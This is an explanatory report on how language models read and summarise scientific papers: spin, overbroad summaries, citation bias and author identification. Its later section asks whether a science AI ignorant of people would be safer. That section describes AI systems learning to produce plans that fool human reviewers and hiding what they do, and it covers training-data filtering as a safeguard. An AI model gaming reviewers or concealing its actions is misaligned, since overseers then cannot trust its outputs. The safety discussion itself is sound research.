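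Models could often recognise spin when asked. They correctly labelled 67% of the cancer abstracts on average, where guessing would get 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 97% correctly. Yet Claude still rated treatments 2.50 points higher after reading spun abstracts when the prompt asked only for a rating.

The spin also carried over into summaries. Yun and colleagues had the models explain each abstract at a fifth-grade level, then had three models rate the treatments from these explanations alone. The gaps were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points, similar to those for the abstracts. The test doesn't show whether summarizing made the spin worse.

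### Different wording or different evidence?

The paired abstracts in this experiment didn't always contain the same numbers, unlike the two versions of the invented knee trial. One trial tested whether adding a new technique to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, would detect more precancerous changes. The spun abstract highlighted women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom detection was 14.4% with the technique and 11.4% without it (p = 0.035). The rewritten abstract gave the figures for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9% (p = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after reading the rewritten one.

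Some difference in rating is reasonable because the first abstract contains better evidence for the technique, even though that evidence is selective. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of persuasive wording and selective reporting. Telling a model to ignore adjectives would not fix the selective reporting, because the model would still need to see the results that the abstract left out.

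The comparison with clinicians is still valid, because they read the same kinds of abstract. But a small gap isn't always a sign of good judgement, since a reader who gave every treatment a 5 would have no gap.

### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of warning the models, each with an instruction to treat spun abstracts more sceptically.

| What the prompt included | Average gap in benefit rating |
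|---|---|
| The abstract only | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier judgement of whether it was spun | 2.59 |
| The correct answer on whether it was spun | 1.94 |
| A request to judge whether it was spun, then rate the treatment | 1.14 |

The last method beat giving the models the correct answer, which is surprising because many of them were poor at detecting spin. The request may have made them more sceptical of every abstract, which would bring the two ratings closer together. GPT-4o Mini's colposcopy ratings fell from 7 to 4 for the spun version and from 3 to 2 for the plain one. Lower ratings are appropriate for treatments that failed their main test, but the experiment didn't include successful trials. A useful follow-up would check whether the same prompt makes models underrate treatments that work.

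The results were weaker on a second set of 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the plain versions. The correct labels reduced the average gap from 1.99 points to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it almost unchanged at 2.00. Asking for both judgements together helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts. GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in its rewrites, which would understate the original gap.

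### Tests of newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. The closest test of newer ones is Windisch (2026), *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 read the titles and abstracts of 250 cancer trials and judged whether each trial had met its primary outcome. All three were right 96% to 97% of the time.

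Windisch then edited the abstracts to reverse the reported outcome. The models followed the edited text in 96% to 99% of cases, even though they may have seen the real results in training. This shows that they were reading the abstract and not just remembering the trial, so they would probably accept an abstract that misreported the outcome.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a replication of Yun and colleagues' experiment, because Windisch didn't select abstracts for spin or ask how beneficial the treatments were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised spin nearly every time and was still influenced by it, so a model that scores well on a direct question about the outcome may still give a biased rating of the treatment. Repeating the original experiment with current models would take little work, since it needs only 60 abstracts.

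### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A model can also exaggerate the findings of a carefully worded paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without saying how many of them it applied to, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

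In one case, a trial found that dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, omitting the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one when the model was simply asked for a summary and when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

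| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy usually made the summaries worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt may have led to more of it, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

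Expert summaries of full medical articles were no broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The difference in likelihood is smaller than that. For example, if 20% of expert summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries had one, which is less than three times the experts' share.

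The definition of "broad" is strict enough that changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" counts, although many readers would see no difference. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were justified. Their results show that models often drop the limits on a finding, which matters a good deal for agents that reason from summaries, as PaperQA2 does.

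Training could be part of the cause. *Less is More* (2026) points out that developers of scientific summarisers commonly use authors' abstracts as model answers, although abstracts can leave out harms or draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. A model trained to imitate these abstracts may learn to do the same.

### What the wording can reveal

Removing authors' wording altogether would also remove useful information. Words like "may" and "suggests" can show how confident the researchers are, and an omission can be just as informative. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, gave OpenAI's o1 model only the conclusions of the 250 cancer abstracts that Windisch later used. It judged 92% of the trials correctly. Ten failed trials looked successful from the conclusion but not from the whole abstract, and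 six of those conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome. In a comparison group of ten failed trials that o1 had judged correctly from the conclusion, only one conclusion left out the overall result. A conclusion that doesn't mention the main result is therefore reason for suspicion.

Text may even help predict whether a finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (2020), Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi turned the words of psychology papers into embeddings and trained a model on papers whose findings other teams had already tried to replicate. On other sets of replicated studies, the model's accuracy ranged from 65% to 78%. It was more accurate with the text than with the papers' reported statistics, and the researchers found no sign that it relied on persuasive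 words or on words such as "remarkable".

Those figures need to be compared with a baseline, because if 60% of the findings in a set fail to replicate, a program that always predicts failure is right 60% of the time. The training set was also small, at fewer than 100 papers, and such a model could learn which topics and methods tend to fail without detecting anything wrong with a particular study. In 2023 the same researchers applied this approach to about 14,000 psychology papers, but nobody has replicated most of those studies, so most of the scores are unchecked. Authors could also learn to imitate the wording that earns a high score. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, set out to run a broader test in which people and programs would assess social-science claims and researchers would replicate a sample of them.

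### Reading past the abstract

The simplest remedy is to read more of the paper. In Koechli and colleagues' test, o1's accuracy rose from 92% when it read only the conclusion to 97% when it also read the methods and results. Reading the full paper may help further. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section. An agent that can open only the abstract, perhaps because of a paywall, would miss these more cautious statements.

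Reading the tables first should help an agent form a view of the results before it sees the authors' interpretation. But none of these experiments tested reading order, and agents did worse on tables than on text in LABBench2.

A program could go further and extract only the numbers. In the knee trial, it could record the difference in pain and its confidence interval, and discard "promising" and "marked". But it would still extract the favourable subgroup's numbers from the spun colposcopy abstract, and it would lose explanations like the one Sun found so useful in the strontium paper.

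Another approach is to compare a paper's claims with its own evidence. Language models can already flag suspicious abstracts fairly well. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model caught all the abstracts with spin in a reference set and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 psychiatry abstracts, which implies a true share of about 39% if its error rates were the same there. *RIGOURATE* (2026) takes each claim in a paper's abstract and introduction, finds the evidence for it, and scores how far the wording goes beyond that evidence. Neither method can detect a result that was left out of the paper.

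A trial registration can expose some of those omissions, because it records the planned outcomes separately from the paper. Agents are good at finding these records, but they also have to decide whether the planned and reported outcomes match, which can take medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" is an acceptable way to describe a planned blood-sugar measure called HbA1c, but "pain" doesn't cover a planned outcome of "pain severity and knee range of motion".

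In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested this matching step on 2,496 pairs of outcomes. Three small open models voting together were right 90% of the time, though always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. Their precision and recall imply that they missed about 7% of mismatches and wrongly labeled about 21% of matches as different. Older models trained for the task did better, but on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

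Registrations are also incomplete. Among trials of gum treatment and heart disease, *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials* found registration details in only three abstracts, and four trials were registered after their first patient was recruited. Researchers who register that late may already have changed their plans. Most laboratory studies of cells and animals are not registered at all, so an agent like Robin or Co-Scientist would have to judge much of what it reads from the paper and any data its authors released.

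## What do papers reveal about the people who wrote them, and does it help prediction?

A reader who can't check a result may judge it by who reported it and where. Papers are full of these social signals, meaning information about their authors and their standing:

- Names and affiliations identify the authors and where they work.
- The journal and the number of citations show how other scientists received the work.
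- Acknowledgements often name funders and helpful colleagues.
- The reference list shows whose work the authors know, and often includes their own.
- Writing style can differ from one research group to another.
- Topics, over many papers, show the order in which a field took up its questions.

A program can easily delete names, journals, acknowledgements and references from a paper, and a language model can reword the prose, but hiding the topics would also remove the science.

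### Identifying the authors of an anonymous paper

Many journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers to reduce bias. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (*Cracking Double-Blind Review*, 2022) tested how well a program could identify the authors anyway. The program read a paper's text, with the title, names and affiliations removed, counted the surnames in its reference list, and chose among 2,070 authors. The researchers counted an answer as right if it named any one of the paper's authors, so a random guess would be right about once in 2,000 tries.

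| What the program used | First 512 words | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.7% | 70.0% |
| Text and references | 60.5% | 73.4% |

With the reference list alone, accuracy was 54.3%, or 43.3% without self-citations. The list was a strong clue, but adding it to the whole text raised accuracy by only 3.4 points. The figure for text reflects topic as well as writing style, because researchers tend to keep to the same topics. The program also had unusually many papers to learn from, an average of 99 per author. When the researchers used 25 papers per author and 5,292 authors, accuracy fell to 56.4%.

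Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, give a better idea of how much identifying an author depends on topic. They showed a 2024 language model, Qwen2.5-72B, only a title and abstract, and asked which of five people was the author. When the other four worked on similar subjects, the model was right 42% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing and therefore a strange baseline for the model's nearly fourfold advantage.

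The researchers also used the model's confidence in each candidate to make a shortlist. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.82 names and included the author 84% of the time. With the most closely matched colleagues, it averaged 2.78 names and included the author 51.5% of the time. A random list of that length would include the author about 56% of the time. An abstract thus reveals the research area, but in the hardest test it didn't help the model tell close colleagues apart.

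A model may also have memorised who wrote a paper. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of ten journal articles published after its training ended, because earlier drafts and news coverage had put the titles and names into its training data. The model stopped recognising the articles only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

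### How selective citation strengthened a weak claim

Reference lists also show which results authors choose to pass on. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce and are damaged by beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg mapped 675 citations about the claim in 242 papers that discussed it.

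Only ten of the papers central to the dispute contained original data on the claim. The four that supported it all came from one laboratory and received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The other six, which weakened or contradicted it, received 6%. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the four supporting papers, so the bias seems to have been against the results and not the researchers.

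The claim also grew stronger as authors repeated it. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that they come before other damage. Review articles spread the claim without adding data, and 63% of the chains of supporting citations ran through a single review. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical results available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities.

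One claim can't show how common this is, but other researchers have found similar cases. According to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, studies of an operation for cancer that has spread to the lungs mostly cited one another, while a paper questioning the operation received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about food through hundreds of documents and claims about water through thousands, looking for citation chains that ended without a source.

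An agent that follows citations from a supportive paper would probably miss the critical ones. PaperQA2 would likely drop them, because it favours papers with citation links to several of its starting papers. An ordinary search by subject should do better, since the neglected papers addressed the same question in similar terms.

### Famous papers and prestigious universities

Language models tend to cite papers that are already famous. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that those that existed had a median citation count of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields concerned. This comparison overstates the models' bias because people also favour famous papers, so human reference lists would be a fairer baseline. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models also favoured recent papers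 and prestigious journals, but showed less bias by gender, ethnicity or country than human authors.

Models favour some papers over others even when signs of a paper's fame are hidden. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models real titles and abstracts from 120 papers on one machine-learning topic. They invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts. For each piece of writing, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite up to ten. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers, especially those on core methods and theory.

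Rewording the abstracts hardly changed these preferences. For GPT-5 mini, the content of the title and abstract explained about 90% of the variation in how often it cited each paper, while the invented names and years explained about 5%. The models may have learned human citation habits in training, or they may apply similar criteria for what makes a paper useful. Experts given the same task showed no clear common preference, but one person completed 41 of the experts' 53 exercises, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

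Visible prestige has a smaller effect, at least on one older model. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review the same ten articles with different invented author names and four real university affiliations. It scored articles attributed to the two less prestigious universities about 1% lower when acting as an editor and 0.6% lower when acting as a reviewer. All ten articles had already appeared in a leading journal, so prestige might matter more for borderline work. It could also have more effect on an agent like PaperQA2, which receives a paper's journal and citation count when it scores evidence.

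### A walk through papers and people

Knowing who works on what can also be useful. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, used it to predict which materials scientists would next link to a valued property, such as ferroelectricity, a form of electric polarisation that can be reversed. They built a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. Their program then took random walks through the network:

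1. It started at the property.
2. It picked a random paper that mentioned the property.
3. It picked a random author or material from that paper.
4. It picked another paper with that author or material, and continued in the same way.

The program removed the authors from each finished walk and treated the remaining sequence of materials and properties as a sentence. It trained embeddings on these sentences, then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to the property's embedding. Authors still affected the ranking because they connected materials in the walks.

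A simpler version calculates the chance of going from a property to a material in two steps, through an author. Suppose half the walks from a property reach a chemist called Brandt. Brandt has written four papers, and one of them lists a material M and one co-author. The chance of reaching M through Brandt is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/16. A material that nobody in the property's field has worked on scores zero.

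When built only from papers published before 2001, the embeddings predicted later reports about energy materials with about twice the precision of a model trained on the words of abstracts. The advantage was larger for COVID-19. Of the 50 drugs the embeddings ranked highest based on research from before 2020, 38% had entered clinical trials by the end of 2020, compared with 10% for the text model. Sourati and Evans describe gains of up to 400%, but 38% is 3.8 times 10%, an increase of 280%.

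The text model was also a weak baseline. Even walks that ignored authors beat it substantially, perhaps because they left out the vague words in abstracts. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Barron and colleagues, 2026), a rerun from Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows the contribution of author information more clearly. It measured what share of the top 50 candidates later counted as discoveries.

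| How candidates were chosen | Thermoelectric materials | COVID-19 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Walks through authors and materials, all equally likely | 83.0% | 52.0% |
| Walks balanced between authors and materials | 79.2% | 48.0% |
| Walks that avoid authors | 64.2% | 44.2% |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 8.9% |

These scores come from whichever number of walks worked best, which a real forecaster could not have known in advance. With too many walks, the score without authors fell below 20% for thermoelectric materials. Wu and colleagues also tried a stopping rule that uses only past data. Under this rule, the advantage of including authors was still about 20 points for thermoelectric materials but shrank to less than four for COVID-19 drugs.

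### Predicting nature or predicting scientists

These tests measure what scientists went on to study, which depends partly on nature and partly on the scientists' own interests. A material counted as a discovery when its formula first appeared in an abstract with the word for the property. A COVID-19 drug counted when it entered a trial, whether or not it later helped patients. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the materials or drugs worked.

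For a positive result to appear, somebody has to test the idea and the idea has to work:

P(positive result) = P(someone tests it) × P(it works, if tested).

Suppose material A has an 80% chance of being tested and a 20% chance of working, while material B has a 10% chance of being tested and a 60% chance of working. A is more likely to produce a positive report (16% against 6%), but a laboratory that can test only one of them should choose B, which is more likely to work.

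Information about authors helps predict when scientists will report a discovery. Sourati and Evans found that scientists usually reported a link between a material and a property sooner when more researchers had already worked on both. Their network could also predict who would make the discoveries. For thermoelectric and ferroelectric materials, 40% of the 50 highest-ranked authors reported a discovery within a year.

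Knowing who the authors are may also tell us something about the second factor, because experts have reasons for testing one drug before another. Separating the two factors would require testing a random sample of candidate drugs, including ones no expert had chosen.

### Looking where no group is placed to look

Sourati and Evans also ran the method in reverse, to find promising ideas that scientists were unlikely to reach soon. They measured plausibility with text embeddings, and measured how far each material was from the property in the network of papers and authors. In simplified form, the combined score is

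(1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance.

A negative β favours ideas close to existing experts, and a positive one favours distant ideas. Suppose a familiar material has a plausibility of 0.8 and a distance of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has 0.7 and 0.9. With β at zero, the familiar material scores higher. With β at 0.3, the familiar one scores 0.59 and the unfamiliar one scores 0.76.

This extends Swanson's approach, which joined two literatures that shared no researchers. As expected, scientists reported fewer of the distant ideas and usually took longer to reach them. Since the researchers couldn't tell from the literature whether the unreported ideas were good, they scored them with physical calculations for materials and networks of protein interactions for diseases. The average scores did not fall much until β reached about 0.4, well after the chance of publication had dropped. The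 best balance was usually at a β between 0.2 and 0.3.

That result is promising, but a good theoretical score doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. Scientists may also have avoided some of these materials for reasons missing from the network, such as cost, toxicity or unpublished failed attempts.

### What removing the signals would take away

Deleting names and affiliations would prevent a model from directly favouring prestigious universities, though it might still recognise a paper from its content. The deletion would also hide useful information. In Greenberg's case, a reader without names could mistake four papers from one laboratory for four independent confirmations. Sourati and Evans's method would lose its record of who has expertise in what, which it needs both to follow scientists and to avoid them. Replacing each name with a consistent code would keep most of this information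 while hiding the person's reputation, although a model might work out who some of the codes represent.

Removing citation counts would make an agent less likely to mistake popularity for evidence, but the citation links help it trace a claim back to its data, as Greenberg did. An agent could keep the links and count independent experiments instead of citations.

Rewording the prose would hide an author's style and some spin, but could also remove signs of doubt. It would do little to reduce the models' shared preferences, which remained after paraphrasing in Alemohammad and colleagues' test.

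A table of only materials, properties and dates would still show what scientists found interesting or convenient. The walks that avoided authors did far better than chance partly because researchers tend to look near earlier discoveries. Similarly, models trained on chemists' published reactions learned which solvents were popular. Removing this remaining signal would require new experiments chosen without regard to human habits, like the random reactions the Haverford chemists ran.

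## What would a scientific AI trained without papers be like?

A paper would still reveal much about its authors after names were deleted and the prose reworded. A more drastic option is to build a scientific AI that never learns from papers. Such a system could still be very good at some tasks, as AlphaFold and WeatherNext are. Some safety researchers would go further and keep most information about people out of the training data, because a system that knows little about people should be worse at deceiving or manipulating them.

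Training a model without papers is a different restriction from keeping it ignorant of people. A model trained on everything except papers would have read novels, news and online arguments, so it would know a lot about people and less about science. To keep a model ignorant of people, its developers would have to leave out nearly all ordinary text.

### The case for knowing little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an advanced AI that designs a city's public transport. Before using a plan, people test the system on made-up cities and judge the results. If the system has learned only about transport, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may produce plans that impress the reviewers but would work badly. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a high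 score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Suppose a fifth of a system's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Then about 69% of the approved plans are good. If the system learns what impresses reviewers, and they start to approve 60% of its bad plans, only about 27% of the approved plans are good, even though the reviewers are no less careful.

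Even if a system knows nothing about people, developers who keep adjusting it until its plans pass review may gradually select for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure on a system that uses its own model of the reviewers.

They also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to satisfy human wishes might work against them, while one built to solve abstract puzzles would probably do less harm. A system that knows psychology well could also more easily hide what it was doing.

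*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a design based on this idea. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it wasn't considering anything else. In a related design, Microscope AI, developers would train a model to predict a dataset, then study the model to find out what it had learned. People would use that knowledge to make decisions, and the model would take no actions. The researchers who found a pattern for phage DNA inside Evo 2 did something similar on a small scale.

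Hubinger doesn't think either restriction guarantees safety. A very capable STEM AI might still develop goals that conflict with human ones, or create a second system that isn't confined to science. Pure prediction is also hard to define. To predict someone's best action in a given situation, a model may have to search for good actions, which is much of what an agent does.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It could still learn from papers and anything else people write. Developers could combine this approach with restricted reading to build a system that has no goals and also knows little about people.

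### Why ignorance could be costly

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise several objections, including that people find it hard to state exactly what they want. A chemist who asks for a cheaper solvent doesn't usually add that it mustn't poison the laboratory staff, because another person would know that. A system that knows nothing about people would need every such condition written down. This is manageable for a task like predicting a protein's shape, where success is easy to define, but much harder for finding a good treatment for a disease.

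Information about people can also leak in through technical data. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, and records of chemical reactions show which ingredients chemists prefer. These small leaks may not matter much, because knowing which solvent chemists like is far from knowing how to deceive them. Medical records or recordings of brain activity could teach a capable model far more about people, and a system for medical research would probably need such data.

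Supervision is another source of leaks. If people check how a system reasons and reward the reasoning they like, the system learns their preferences. Developers could reward only results that a machine can check, such as a proof or a measured yield, but they would lose a chance to catch bad reasoning early.

Hubinger mainly objects that STEM AI couldn't help with research on making AI safe for people, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the work needed to control it. But it might also cure major diseases, which would be reason enough for some developers to build one.

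### Leaving hazardous subjects out of training

Developers have tested the effects of removing hazardous topics, though not the scientific literature as a whole, from a model's training data. These experiments mainly measure knowledge rather than the ability to deceive, but they show whether a gap in training produces a lasting gap in knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. They tested the models with questions on relatively harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. The researchers saw no loss of ability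 in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models were also fairly hard to teach the missing knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. That is still a small amount of training, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable text may be the greater obstacle, since the public datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

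For an open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could see the abstract that contained the answer. This is the most important result for science agents because it means a model can use a paper on a subject largely missing from its training. Withholding papers from training therefore achieves little if the finished system can search for them. The researchers suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. O'Brien later warned in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone isn't enough for models that anyone can download and modify.

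Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect from an experiment at Anthropic that removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin over guessing, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Tests of other abilities showed no significant loss. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model that knew the subject well.

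A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful documents in a test set that a language model had written. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect the real documents were too different from the test documents.

### Removing a whole field

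Medicine is closer in size to a whole scientific literature. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a language model's training data while keeping biology. They had a classifier label individual tokens as medical instead of deleting whole documents, so they could keep the rest of a document that mentioned medicine only briefly. In one version, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker. Short passages can matter. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

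Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

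*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removes only biology articles with one that also removes medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. It also tests a method that trains on everything but directs biology into a reserved set of parameters, which developers can remove afterwards. At any given level of general knowledge, this method removed more biology knowledge than either filter. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops a similar idea with removable modules, so that one training run can produce versions of a model with different abilities. It worked about as well as filtering when the training data was fully labelled, and much better when only some of it was.

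A model trained without text can have gaps too. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to three billion parameters. In the largest model, the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, while predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Much of the loss was in retroviral proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost abilities and cost at most about $80 in computing. Leaving out text doesn't make a model safe if its remaining data covers a hazardous subject. Leaving out that data too gives only temporary protection once others can retrain the model.

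### Would the same method remove deception?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other teams that filtered out toxic text had found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour.

Deception seems closer to a general tendency. Stories, news reports, court cases and advertisements all contain examples of people misleading one another, so a filter that removed a few obvious documents would probably leave plenty to learn from. As an idea for future work, Chen and colleagues suggest removing only AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. This might keep a model from learning specific strategies, though it might think of them anyway.

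### Models that have read only old books

A model trained only on text from before a certain date has read papers, but none published later. Researchers can test whether it can make a discovery that people made after that date. Its ignorance differs from the kind Kumar and Garrabrant want, because old books and newspapers are full of information about people.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They mention Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They also suggest testing whether such models could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, but they don't report running either test.

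In one test, models trained on pre-1931 text tried to learn to program in Python, a language from decades later. Each model got a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but it is very far from inventing a new theory.

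Models trained on modern web text did much better at programming, as expected, since the web contains a lot of code. A modern version of talkie with the same design also did better on tests of general knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Poor scans may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on old text from ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A date-limited model may therefore fail to make a discovery because its text is poor, rather than because it lacks later papers.

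A success could be misleading for the opposite reason, because later knowledge can leak into the training text through modern introductions to old books or wrong dates in catalogues. An earlier version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to help train talkie to hold a conversation. This brought in modern habits, and the smaller version started to answer in numbered lists.

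Leaks of later text into the training data matter most when the goal is to rediscover physics. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a model with 3.29 billion parameters, trained further on physics texts from before 1900 as a step towards reinforcement learning for discovery. Its developer started from a model restricted to pre-1900 text because the standard version of GPT-1900 had been trained on some later text. If the standard version produced an idea from twentieth-century physics, it would be hard to tell whether it had derived the idea or learned it from that text.

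Another way to measure the effect of a cutoff is to test how well a model predicts later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this for TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. The model needed 1.235 bits per byte to predict text from before its cutoff and 1.604 for later text, an increase of 30%. The increase was 41% for talkie and 42% for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. Later text was harder for all three models to predict, but a model that predicts the news badly could still solve a problem in physics.

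A series of models with different training cutoffs could be more informative. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. As an ablation of training text, researchers could give the same scientific problem to versions with cutoffs before and after an important group of papers, and estimate what those papers added.

### Three ways to build one

Developers could train a predictor only on data, add curated databases to it, or add a separate language model that reads papers and passes on their claims in a stripped-down form. No experiment has compared complete scientific systems that keep papers out in different ways, so a comparison has to rest on reasoning.

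| Design | Who chooses the question | Who interprets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data-only predictor | People | People |
| Predictor with curated databases | People, helped by gaps in the database | People, helped by its labels |
| Predictor with a separate reader | People, influenced by what the reader passes on | People, and the reader if they ask it to explain |

Robin's search for a treatment for dry macular degeneration shows how the designs would differ. A data-only predictor might estimate how much each of 2,000 drugs would increase phagocytosis in retinal cells. But its users would first have to know that phagocytosis mattered in this disease, and afterwards judge whether an effect in cultured cells was likely to help patients. They would probably need papers for both, so this design leaves the reading to people. Its safety advantage is that the system has little opportunity to persuade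 anyone with a list of numbers.

With curated databases, the system might suggest phagocytosis itself by following recorded links from the disease to a process, then to an enzyme and a drug. The developers would have to remove the databases' written summaries and paper numbers. The databases would still reflect what scientists prefer to study, but this seems unlikely to help the system manipulate scientists.

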